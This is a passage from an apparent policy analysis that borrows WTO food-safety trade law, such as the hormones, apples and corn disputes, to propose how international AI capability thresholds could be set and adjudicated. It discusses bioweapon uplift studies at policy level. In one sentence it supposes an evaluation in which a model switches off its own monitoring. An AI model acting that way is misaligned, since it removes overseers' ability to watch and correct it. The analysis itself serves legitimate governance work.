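The zilpaterol debate is the best evidence for keeping the two bodies separate. Almost every government accepted JECFA's finding that residues within the limits would not harm consumers, but they still split 88 to 49 over whether Codex should endorse a drug that many countries reject for other reasons. If one committee had assessed the drug and set the limit, opponents would have had a strong reason to attack the toxicology, and outsiders could not have told whether the dispute was about the science or the endorsement.

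There were exceptions even here. Thailand agreed that JECFA's work was sound but complained that it covered too few of the organs that people in some countries eat. The ractopamine dispute was less clear-cut because the EU objected partly on scientific grounds, relying on a 2009 opinion from its food safety authority, and partly on ethical grounds, about animal health and welfare.

Separation disadvantages governments whose objections are ethical. In the zilpaterol debate, several delegations argued that national bans on growth promoters were outside Codex's mandate, and that a government that disliked the limits could "abstain from acceptance". Codex has leaned this way since 1995, when it adopted principles on the role of science despite opposition from the EU's members. Critics can fairly say that the expert stage settles too much, because a government that accepts the toxicology has few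 arguments left.

The two stages also overlap more than they appear to. When the expert committee chooses a safety factor of 100 or 1,000, it is partly choosing how much risk to accept. The Appellate Body refused to build a strict separation into trade law, noting that the SPS Agreement mentions "risk assessment" but never "risk management". Governments that lose a vote also start to take an interest in who the experts are, as the EU's plans in 2012 show. In 1995, Codex asked FAO and WHO to be more open about how they choose experts, the experts' interests and geographical balance.

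For AI, two bodies still look better than one, provided that the experts publish their safety margins separately from their measurements. Suppose the experts run an uplift study on biological weapons, using a model that scores 40 percent on a standard biology test. Novices helped by the model do no better than novices with a search engine, so 40 percent is something like a no-effect dose. The experts might then recommend a threshold of 30 percent, because users may get more out of the model than the testers did. Governments could accept the 40 percent figure and still argue about the 10-point margin.

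The comparison with toxicology doesn't hold for the safety factor, though. Toxicologists have decades of experience with dividing by 100, and they can usually assume that a smaller dose does less harm. Nobody knows whether a model with half the test score gives half as much help. A model can also improve after the test if somebody connects it to better tools, whereas a dose of ractopamine stays the same. The experts would have to base the margin on studies of how much models typically gain in this way, and revise it regularly.

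The experts would also need access to the models. In the hormones case, the EU complained that the United States and Canada had approved one hormone, melengestrol acetate, but would not share their studies of it, which they said were confidential. AI companies hold even more of the relevant evidence. If an expert body can see only what the companies publish, its threshold will depend on what they choose to reveal.

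### Who could do this for AI

No existing AI body combines the functions of JECFA and Codex, but five institutions have some of them.

| Candidate | Who decides | Useful for a common threshold | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of government AI institutes, launched in 2024 | Officials of the member governments | Members have staff who test advanced models | China was not a founding member; no power to adopt thresholds |
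| UN scientific panel on AI, created in 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Members from every region | Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it; it does no testing |
| ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies | National standards bodies, by a large majority | An established voting rule; standing in trade law | Its AI standards cover how an organisation manages risk, not what a model may do |
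| EU code of practice | Independent experts drafted it; the Commission approved it | Legal effect | One jurisdiction; companies set their own risk tiers |
| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 contributors in an individual capacity | American and Chinese scientists and companies work on one text | No mandate to set thresholds |

The institutes have the technical skill that a JECFA for AI would need, but their staff work for governments. JECFA's members are supposed to be independent, which is one reason almost everybody could accept its findings on zilpaterol. A Chinese regulator might not accept a finding from a group of mainly Western government laboratories, however careful the work. The UN panel would have fewer such problems, but it could only review tests that others had run.

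The Singapore Consensus shows that scientists from rival countries can agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part, but the list includes nobody from the US government. For biological and chemical weapons, the text calls for uplift studies and "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". It offers no figures and describes itself as "not a policy document". It would be a good source of members and questions for an expert committee.

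The EU code is the only candidate that already works somewhat like a Codex standard. The AI Act reserves the formal presumption of conformity for European harmonised standards, but lets developers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until those exist. In practice the effect is similar, since a company that follows the code has much less to explain. But the code protects companies from a regulator, while a Codex standard protects governments from one another. If Japan adopted the EU code word for word and used it to restrict an American model, the United States would not have to presume that Japan was acting fairly unless a treaty required it to.

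ISO and IEC could supply a standard that trade law already recognises, because governments are expected to use international standards as a basis for their product rules under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Their existing AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, leave each organisation to define its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both comply while one released a model that the other would have withheld. ISO and IEC seem better suited to standardising the tests than to choosing the threshold.

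### What AI experts want

The best evidence on what specialists think about this is a survey. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a joint project of researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 experts in late 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 127 of them answered the question on who should set thresholds:

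| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Leaving thresholds to companies was the least popular of the 98 statements, although companies set most existing capability thresholds. Respondents were probably worried about conflicts of interest, because they gave one of their highest ratings, 1.54, to the statement that these can influence the process. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56) and that countries harmonise (1.14).

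The support for mixed panels is harder to interpret. None of the five options resembled Codex, where independent experts advise and governments decide, so the survey can't show whether respondents would have preferred that. A panel's decisions would also depend on who sits on it. Respondents from companies slightly opposed using compute thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Company respondents also opposed separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), which the others favoured (0.52). A panel with more seats for industry might well draw up a different list of thresholds from the same evidence.

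Of the respondents who gave a location, nearly a third were in the United States and another 30 percent were in Britain or France, so the survey is weak evidence about what the Chinese or Indian government would accept. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking detailed questions about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable. The survey is still good evidence that specialists distrust companies to set thresholds alone.

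In Codex, governments vote, while consumer groups and other organisations attend as observers. An AI agreement could do the same and give observers a formal right to submit evidence to the experts and get a written reply. This would give civil society and companies a voice without letting developers vote on their own limits. Openness about voting also matters. In 1995, Consumers International complained that the way Codex had reached some of its decisions did nothing for transparency.

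### Consensus or a vote

The growth-promoter disputes offer evidence against both consensus and simple majority voting. Under consensus, any determined group can block a standard indefinitely, as happened with BST. Under a simple majority, the standard passes but the losers ignore it and may start to doubt the institution. Requiring a larger majority would help with legitimacy but cause more deadlock. If Codex had required two-thirds of the votes cast, all three sets of limits would have failed, zilpaterol by four votes. ISO requires two-thirds of its participating members to vote in favour, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The zilpaterol limits would have failed that test too, since 36 percent voted against.

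Delay would be worse for AI thresholds than for meat standards. Codex could take eleven years over zilpaterol because the drug did not change. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons within three months of publishing a new policy. A threshold that took even two years to negotiate might describe abilities that every model on the market already had.

Votes also have different consequences when the agreement sets a minimum. The SPS Agreement sets none, so countries that lose a Codex vote risk only a weaker legal position if their rules are stricter than the standard. An AI agreement with a common minimum would require governments to restrain their own developers. If 40 governments outvoted 20, and the 20 included the United States and China, the majority would impose duties on the two countries with most of the leading developers. Those two would probably refuse,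 as the EU did over beef, and the threshold would then restrain very few dangerous models.

One solution is to use a different decision rule for each of a threshold's two legal effects. The duty to restrain domestic developers should bind only governments that have accepted it. To keep acceptance from taking years, a treaty could let a revised threshold take effect automatically for every party that does not object within, say, 90 days. Parties to the main convention on safety at sea update its technical rules in a similar way.

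A two-thirds vote could be enough for tribunals to presume that a government acts lawfully when it applies the threshold equally to domestic and foreign models. A government that voted against the threshold could still set its own rules at home, but its developers would have to meet the threshold to sell in countries that had adopted it.

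## Judging a threshold when qualified experts disagree

A government that sets a stricter threshold than the common one will eventually have to defend the science behind it, probably against scientists as well qualified as its own. In trade law, the SPS Agreement requires a measure to rest on a risk assessment but does not specify what to do when experts disagree. The Appellate Body worked out most of the answer in two rulings on beef hormones, in 1998 and 2008, and one on apples, in 2010.

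### What counts as a risk

Most of the studies the EU cited to defend its hormone ban had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. The WTO Appellate Body therefore agreed with the panel in 1998 that no risk assessment supported the ban, but it rejected much of the panel's reasoning.

The panel had equated the "potential" for harm with the "probability" of harm. The Appellate Body pointed out that "potential" means only that harm is possible. A government therefore need not show that harm is likely, and a panel may not demand a minimum level of risk.

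The risk does have to be "ascertainable". No scientist can prove that a substance will never hurt anyone, and the Appellate Body held that this remaining "theoretical uncertainty" does not count. The island has an ascertainable risk if inspectors have found the fly in one shipment of mangoes in a million, but not if its only worry is that fruit might carry an undiscovered insect.

Under an AI agreement with the same test, a government could restrict a model that had helped testers past a difficult step in making a weapon, no matter how few people would try to make one, but it could not restrict a model merely because nobody had proved it harmless. Loss of control is harder to classify, because an argument that a capable system might one day escape supervision looks theoretical, while an evaluation in which a model switched off its own monitoring would be evidence of an ascertainable risk.

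The EU had also argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would fail to catch them. The panel refused to consider this, treating it as a question of enforcement rather than science. The Appellate Body called such an exclusion a "fundamental legal error", because a risk assessment may cover harm in "human societies as they actually exist". But the EU still lost on this point because nobody had assessed the risk of misuse. The best evidence was a conference paper that set out a framework for analysing the problem but did not investigate what was happening on farms or at the border.

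Misuse is the main worry about many AI models, so a tribunal for AI should adopt this ruling. A government could then consider the chance that users will get around a developer's safeguards, if it had evidence, for example from paying skilled people to try.

### One cancer in a million women

Under the SPS Agreement, a measure must be "based on" a risk assessment. The panel wanted proof that EU institutions had taken the studies into account when they made the ban. The WTO Appellate Body required only that the assessment "reasonably support" the measure, even if the government had not considered it when adopting the measure. This helps governments whose rules are older than the evidence, but it also lets them ban something first and look for reasons afterwards.

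A risk assessment need not follow the majority of scientists. The Appellate Body recognised that responsible governments may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially when lives are at stake.

The EU seemed to have such an opinion. Dr Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel, said in 1997 that of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. He thought that several thousand of those cancers might be related to oestrogens from all sources outside the body, and that one would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens as prescribed. The panel dismissed the figure as a statistical range of "0 to 1 in a million". The Appellate Body observed in a footnote that the EU had 371 million people, so up to 371 might get cancer from such meat. Lucier's estimate covered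 only women, so about half that number would be closer to it.

A risk of that size could have been enough, since the agreement sets no minimum. The EU lost because the number came from Lucier, who had not studied hormone residues in meat or supervised anybody who had. The scientists who had studied the residues concluded that proper use was safe, and the Appellate Body held that his "single divergent opinion" was not enough to overturn their conclusions. The EU also relied on reports from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which showed that the hormones can cause cancer but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body found the reports relevant but not "sufficiently specific".

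This requirement can be hard to meet. To detect one extra case per million women against a background of 110,000, researchers would need to follow more than a trillion women. Nobody could confirm or refute Lucier's figure by counting cancers, so evidence about a risk that small has to be indirect, as does evidence about rare AI disasters. A tribunal should accept indirect evidence, such as experiments on separate steps of an attack, but it can still insist that the evidence concern the model and the harm in question. An eminent scientist's general warning about AI would lack that specificity, as Lucier's estimate did.

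Requiring specific evidence is unfair when the other side holds it. The EU also lost on melengestrol acetate, the hormone whose studies the United States and Canada would not share, and the panel had almost no evidence about it. Under an AI agreement, if a developer withholds its test results, its government should not be able to complain that the restricting government's assessment is too general.

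### How closely a tribunal should look

In the first hormones case, the EU wanted panels to accept a government's view of the facts if it was reasonable and unbiased, as the WTO's rules on anti-dumping duties require. At the other extreme is *de novo* review, in which a panel examines the facts afresh and reaches its own conclusion. The WTO Appellate Body rejected both and told panels to make "an objective assessment of the facts", which gave them little guidance. It found that the panel had misrepresented its experts on one question, but excused this because the mistake was not "egregious".

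The guidance came ten years later, in a second dispute. After losing the first, the EU drew on 17 new studies and in 2003 replaced its ban with a permanent one on the hormone oestradiol-17β and a provisional one on the other five. The United States and Canada kept their trade sanctions, and the EU brought a complaint. The panel consulted six scientists, summarised their answers, and followed either the majority or whichever view seemed most specific and best supported.

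In 2008 the WTO Appellate Body ruled that the panel had done the wrong job. A panel should not decide whether a government's risk assessment is correct, only whether it is "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". To do this, the panel should:

1. identify the science on which the government relied;
2. check that it comes from a qualified and respected source and meets the standards of its field;
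3. check that the government's reasoning from that science is objective and coherent; and
4. decide whether the results sufficiently justify the measure.

The main scientific dispute was whether oestradiol has a safe dose. The EU said that the hormone damages genes directly, so no dose is certain to be harmless. The United States and Canada said there was a safe threshold, well above the amounts in meat. Dr Cogliano, one of the six experts, told the panel that neither position had been demonstrated and that each side was using an assumption to interpret the evidence. The panel still decided against the EU. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have asked whether Cogliano's answer showed that the EU's position had some scientific support. Dr Guttenplan, another expert, thought the EU had done "a thorough job" of identifying possible harm, although the evidence that the harm would occur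 was weak. The panel never explained why his assessment did not help the EU.

The panel had also noted that the experts who answered considered the risk too small to calculate. The Appellate Body replied that it was not the job of the panel or its experts to decide whether the risk was appreciable. It reversed the panel's findings but did not rule that the new ban was lawful.

### Australia's apples

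The test in the 2008 ruling favours cautious governments but does not guarantee that they win. Australia had kept out New Zealand apples for ninety years (Lewis 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*), then proposed to admit them under conditions so strict that New Zealand brought a case.

Australia had a long and elaborate risk assessment, which the WTO Appellate Body's 2010 report describes in detail. Its experts divided the journey of a pest from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian tree into steps. They estimated a range of probabilities for each step, often by judgement, and used simulation software to combine them. They then converted the result into a verbal label and looked up the overall risk in a table. For the apple leafcurling midge, a small fly, they did this twice, once with their own estimate of how many apples were infested and once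 with New Zealand's data:

| | Australia's estimate | New Zealand's data |
|---|---|---|
| Apples carrying the midge | 4.1% | 0.13% |
| Chance that it enters, establishes itself and spreads (median) | 73% | 51% |
| Label for that chance | High | Moderate |
| Label for the damage | Low | Low |
| Overall risk | Low | Low |

Australia accepted only "very low" risk, and the risk from the midge was above that level either way. The risk categories were so broad that a thirtyfold difference in the evidence did not change the result. Schropp (2012), in *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)*, describes the assessment as "riddled with scientific uncertainty".

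The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that Australia's risk assessment lacked adequate scientific support, and that a government relying on expert judgement must still show how its experts reached their conclusions. Australia then opened its market.

The Appellate Body also decided that panels should defer less to governments when they ask whether a lighter rule would be enough. *Australia* (2010), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, quotes the passage. The panel had repeatedly warned itself against *de novo* review, and the Appellate Body called this caution "misplaced" under Article 5.6, although it is right when a panel reviews a government's risk assessment. The difference makes sense because the government may not have assessed the alternative, so the panel has to decide for itself whether the alternative works. If a developer offered identity checks on customers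 in place of a ban, a tribunal for AI would need the same freedom to judge whether the checks work, and enough technical staff to do so.

### Avocados and corn

More recent rulings have mostly depended on whether the government had a proper risk assessment at all. In 2022 a WTO panel ruled against Costa Rica's restrictions on fresh avocados from Mexico. Costa Rica feared avocado sunblotch, a disease that infected seed can carry, so the danger depended largely on people planting the stones of avocados sold for eating. The panel found that Costa Rica's risk assessment lacked adequate scientific support.

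The next case was against Mexico, under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which has similar rules on health measures. In February 2023, Mexico banned genetically modified corn in dough and tortillas and told government agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. Kobayashi's *Mexico — Measures Concerning Genetically Engineered Corn* lists Mexico's reasons as biodiversity, rural communities, food heritage and human health. The United States exported $4.8 billion of corn to Mexico in the first ten months of 2024, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

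In December 2024 the panel found that Mexico's corn rules were not based on international standards or on an appropriate risk assessment, according to an extract published by CBAN (2024), a Canadian campaign group. Kobayashi notes that even the instruction to phase the corn out counted as a health measure, because it could discourage trade. Export Compliance Daily's *USMCA Dispute Panel Rules Against Mexico's GMO Corn Decree* (2024) quotes the panel as accepting that Mexico was addressing "genuine concerns in good faith". The panel suggested that Mexico address those concerns through a proper risk assessment.

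IATP (2025), an American research and advocacy group, complains that the panel relied on the US version of most disputed facts and "invoked questionable science". If so, the panel did what the Appellate Body told panels in 2008 not to do. But the missing risk assessment was a separate problem that even a more deferential panel would have had to address. A government that restricts an AI model out of sincere concern could lose for the same reason if it has not written down how the model could cause harm.

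### Is science a neutral yardstick?

Legal scholars disagree about whether tribunals should use science to judge these disputes at all. Robert Howse, a trade lawyer, has argued that the requirement for scientific evidence can improve democratic decisions, because citizens can debate the evidence a government has to publish. Alan Sykes, an economist and lawyer, argues that a tribunal that takes the requirement seriously will override governments that simply want less risk, while one that defers to those governments will stop very little protectionism.

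Jacqueline Peel, an Australian environmental lawyer, questions whether tribunals can judge these disputes on science alone. Whenever the evidence runs out, scientists make value choices, such as which assumption to adopt in the meantime. A tribunal that then presents its decision as purely scientific hides a choice about how cautious to be. Peel thinks tribunals should decide how closely to review a case based on the kind of risk and how uncertain it is.

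The cases support Peel on the facts. Cogliano said almost the same thing about oestradiol, and Australia's labels also contained choices that no experiment could settle. But Sykes's dilemma looks less severe after 2008, because a tribunal can ask whether a government's reasoning is coherent without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The EU avoided a finding against its new ban under that test, and Australia failed it two years later, so the test does distinguish some assessments from others. The EU's 17 studies also give Howse's argument some support, since the EU might not have funded them if it had won in 1998.

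The test works best in a field that already has standards, and AI risk assessment has few. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods to model risk but does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what the state of the art is. Engineers who assess nuclear plants can list most of the ways a plant might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. It is also hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. For now, a tribunal could check whether a government had stated its assumptions and explained its estimates, but it would struggle to reject a method as disreputable.

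### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

The best experiment on whether AI could help amateurs make biological weapons produced an ambiguous result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

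For eight weeks, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. Four of those with AI (5.2 percent) and five of those without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure.

The result for the whole workflow therefore shows no benefit, but other results suggest one. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.6. They did this after the trial, so the estimate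 is weaker evidence than the main result.

The trial was too small for its main question because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. They calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

So two governments could read the same trial correctly and reach opposite conclusions. The published range implies roughly an 85 percent chance that AI helped at all and, if the uncertainty has the usual bell shape on a logarithmic scale, about a 13 percent chance that it at least doubled success on a typical task. A government that wanted developers to rule out a doubling would restrict the models, while one that wanted proof of a doubling before it acted would not. They would disagree about the burden of proof, and a second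 trial would help only if it were large enough to narrow the range.

### Why developers acted anyway

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the safeguards for its lower weapons threshold because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Opus 4 was one of the models the novices used that summer. Anthropic again treated the lower threshold as reached in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

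The trial does not refute Anthropic's decision about Opus 4, because Anthropic had asked whether it could rule out serious help, while Hong and colleagues asked whether they could detect it. The trial is even weaker evidence about Opus 5.5, which came out more than a year after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, which makes the trial easier than a real attempt. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have got more help from the same models.

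Other studies measure something different under the same name. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten novices without a scientific background on written questions and 47 novices with one on programming tasks, all on a computer. Such studies are cheaper and easier to repeat with each new model, but they cannot show whether anyone could carry out the work by hand. If a government restricted a model on this evidence alone, it would have the same difficulty the EU had with the cancer agency's reports, because the evidence would be relevant but not specific to the harm. The laboratory trial is specific to the harm but not to the model being restricted. A convincing assessment would probably combine the two by giving old and new models the same computer tests and repeating part of the laboratory work when the new model did much better.

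Under the test in the 2008 ruling, a government that restricted Opus 5.5 on such evidence should win, because a respectable source would support its view and it would have explained its inference from the old models to the new one. But another government might be accused of letting a developer release a model above the common minimum. If the tribunal asked only whether that government's position had respectable support, the government could always win, because there will always be a qualified sceptic to cite.

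The SPS Agreement never had this problem because it sets no minimum. An AI agreement with a minimum should apply the deferential test only to governments that go beyond it. When a government is accused of falling below it, the tribunal should decide for itself whether the model has crossed the threshold, as panels do for alternative measures under Article 5.6. Tribunals would then have more power over lax governments than over cautious ones. Governments that want to keep their companies free of restrictions will object, but without that power they could treat the minimum as optional.

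### Choosing experts when most work for developers

A tribunal that decides such questions needs independent scientists, and the second hormones case shows how easily it can choose scientists who are not independent. Two of the panel's six experts, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had helped write the evaluations of the hormones by JECFA, the international committee whose work underlies the Codex limits. Boisseau had chaired its 1999 session. In its new assessment, the EU said JECFA's evaluations were inadequate. The panel thought the two men's knowledge of JECFA made them more useful, and asked them whether the EU's assessment was sound. The WTO Appellate Body held that anyone in their position would naturally compare the EU's work with their own and defend their own, and that the panel had denied the EU a fair process.

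The Appellate Body expects experts to have strong opinions and did not object to those who did. It also accepted that Boobis could advise the panel although he had received money from a pharmaceutical company, because the EU had not shown that the company was linked to veterinary drugs or the hormones.

These rules need changing for AI, where experts' employers have more at stake. A ruling on one company's model sets a precedent for every company that trains similar ones, so money from any of them creates a conflict of interest. But excluding everyone with a conflict would leave hardly anyone. Suppose that 60 people in the world understand a certain kind of test well, and that 35 work for developers, 12 depend on developers' grants or contracts and six helped to write the common threshold. That leaves seven, a few of whom will belong to campaign groups with a declared position, and the WTO's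 rules of conduct require experts to disclose such membership too.

The tribunal can get round the shortage by separating two jobs. Witnesses explain how a test works and answer questions from both sides. Advisers help the tribunal to judge the evidence. Almost anybody can be a witness, and the strict rules need apply only to advisers:

| The candidate | Second hormones ruling | Proposed rule for AI |
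|---|---|---|
| Has published strong views on the subject | May advise | May advise, after disclosing them |
| Has received money from a company in the industry | May advise, unless there is a link to the disputed product | Witness only, if the money came from a developer of advanced models in the past three years |
| Helped to write the assessment or standard in dispute | May not evaluate a rival assessment | Witness only |

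The three-year period is a compromise. A longer one would exclude more people with recent knowledge of how companies test their models, and a shorter one would let people advise on a former employer's product while still holding shares in the company. Anyone who still holds shares should be a witness, no matter how long ago they left.

Candidates should also disclose the relevant facts instead of judging for themselves whether they have a conflict of interest. Boisseau had declared that, as a former civil servant, he had none. The Appellate Body pointed out that the panel should have decided that, and that his statement did not mention JECFA, although his CV did. Staff of government AI institutes could easily make the same mistake because developers do not pay their salaries, but their institute may have tested the model in dispute or advised the government that restricted it.

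The rule on authorship also affects the standing expert committee that would recommend common thresholds. Its members could not advise a tribunal when a government challenged their own work. Governments should therefore keep some of the best experts off the committee, and could agree in advance on a separate list of tribunal advisers.

Many advisers need not be AI specialists. The hardest questions about the trial with 153 novices are about its statistical power, how far laboratory results apply outside the laboratory, and whether a post hoc analysis deserves much weight. Medical statisticians and virologists can answer those questions, and few of them work for AI companies.

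The tribunal should be less strict about who paid for a study than about who advises on it, because a good design can protect the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before participants started work, an independent statistician assigned people to the groups, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. A tribunal that rejected all industry-funded research would lose the best available evidence.

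Finally, the tribunal should ask its advisers narrow questions. It should ask whether competent people in the field use the government's method and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, not whether the adviser would have reached the same conclusion. Each adviser should answer separately and in writing, so that the tribunal sees any minority view and the reasons for it instead of a compromise. The tribunal should also pay the advisers and arrange their access to the model itself, since a developer that controls either could reward an answer that favors it.

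## Acting before the evidence is sufficient

The SPS Agreement generally requires a government to base its rule on a risk assessment, but sometimes the government has to decide before anyone can make one. When a developer finishes a new AI model, the only evidence may be a few worrying test results, and a proper laboratory trial takes months. A government that restricts the model in the meantime will probably cite the precautionary principle. The EU cited the principle in the first hormones case, with little success.

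### What the principle adds to a treaty

The EU argued that the precautionary principle had become part of customary international law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" rather than a principle, and Canada called it an emerging principle of law. The WTO Appellate Body declined to decide, calling a ruling "unnecessary, and probably imprudent". It noted that the International Court of Justice had not listed the principle among the new environmental norms it recognised in a 1997 case about locks on the Danube.

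The Appellate Body said that precaution cannot excuse a measure that breaks the SPS Agreement's rules, so the EU still needed a risk assessment. But it found that the agreement leaves room for precaution, both in each government's right to demand more protection than the international standard gives and in Article 5.7, which allows provisional measures. It added that a panel judging whether evidence is sufficient should remember that responsible governments tend to act prudently when harm may be irreversible. The hormone ban still broke the agreement. It was permanent, and the EU had told the panel that it was not relying on Article 5.7.

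Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that experts disagree about the probability, and base their argument on the size of the harm and general agreement that the risk is above zero. That would not be enough under the SPS rulings, because a risk that merely cannot be ruled out counts as theoretical. They also concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, so a court that accepted their argument would have to decide how much regulation it requires. The drafters of an AI agreement would do better to specify when a government may act before the evidence is sufficient.

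### Four conditions

Japan relied on Article 5.7 in a dispute with the United States over fruit and nuts. It banned imports of eight products, including apples, cherries and walnuts, because they can carry the codling moth. An exporting country could get the ban lifted for a product by proving that a treatment, usually fumigation with methyl bromide, gave as much protection as the ban. Japan then required new tests for each additional variety, so a country that had proved the treatment on one variety of cherry had to prove it again on the next.

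Some tests had given different results for different varieties, but the panel found nothing to show that the variety caused the difference. Japan therefore lacked sufficient evidence for its rule on the four products the panel examined. Its fallback was that the rule was provisional. In the WTO Appellate Body's *Japan* (1999), the report on the appeal, the Appellate Body read Article 5.7 as setting four conditions:

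1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The government tries to obtain the further information it needs for a more objective risk assessment.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A government must meet all four conditions. Japan had argued that meeting the conditions about evidence was enough to qualify for the exemption, and that it was in any case learning from the successful import of approved varieties. The Appellate Body replied that the information must bear on the question, and Japan's did not show whether fumigation works less well on some varieties than on others. A reasonable period for review depends partly on how hard the information is to get. The panel had found that getting it would be relatively easy, and Japan had been under the duty to review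 for four years. Japan lost, though neither the panel nor the Appellate Body decided whether the evidence had been insufficient to begin with.

The mango island would lose in the same way if it banned mangoes over a newly discovered fly and then spent four years counting flies in papayas.

Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, points out that a government may take a provisional measure for good reasons and then refuse to do the research. If a tribunal strikes the measure down, people lose their protection against a danger that nobody has studied because officials were idle, but if it lets the measure stand, the duty to investigate has no force. The rulings do not resolve this problem, and an AI agreement needs to.

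### Two centuries of fire blight

Four years later Japan invoked Article 5.7 again, to defend restrictions on American apples meant to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. The panel found the risk negligible and the restrictions "clearly disproportionate" to it. Ripe apples without symptoms were unlikely to be infected, and no experiment had demonstrated a route by which the bacteria could get from an infected apple to a tree.

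Japan argued first that the evidence was sufficient to justify its fire blight restrictions, and then that, if it was not, Article 5.7 must apply. The WTO Appellate Body treated these as separate questions. Evidence is insufficient under Article 5.7 only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, so evidence can fail to justify a rule without being insufficient in this sense. Scientists and growers had accumulated 200 years of studies and experience with fire blight, which was enough for an adequate assessment, but that assessment did not support Japan's restrictions.

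Japan also argued that Article 5.7 should cover "unresolved uncertainty", meaning questions that had stayed open despite all the research, such as how the disease had crossed oceans. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because Article 5.7 refers to insufficient evidence, not scientific uncertainty.

A government therefore does not always have either a permanent or a provisional rule available to it, as the WTO Appellate Body confirmed in the second hormones case. Applied to AI, its reasoning gives four situations:

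| State of the evidence | What the government may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to assess the risk, which is more than the government accepts | Restrict the model while the assessment holds | Several trials show that novices succeed twice as often with the model |
| Enough to assess the risk, which the government accepts or the assessment does not confirm | Nothing | Large trials find no meaningful help |
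| Too little to assess the risk, but some sign of it | Restrict the model provisionally and investigate | The model does well on written weapons questions, but nobody has tried it in a laboratory |
| Too little to assess the risk, and no sign of it | Nothing | Nobody has tested the model |

The bottom row is reasonable for mangoes but dangerous for AI, because a developer could stay in it by not looking for hazards. An AI agreement should let governments require tests before release even when they have no specific reason to suspect a model. Japan defended its rule on varieties as only a request for information, and lost because the tests it demanded had no rational connection to a risk. A government that asked for the tests on a common list would avoid that problem.

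### Reopening a settled question

The EU defended its provisional ban on five hormones under Article 5.7. JECFA had already assessed them, so the EU had to show that the evidence, once considered sufficient, no longer was.

One of its arguments was about children. In 1994 Klein and colleagues published a method of measuring the hormone oestradiol that was 100 times more sensitive than the usual one, and found much less of it in children before puberty than scientists had believed. If a child's body makes very little of the hormone, the same residue in beef adds proportionally more. JECFA had relied on the older measurements.

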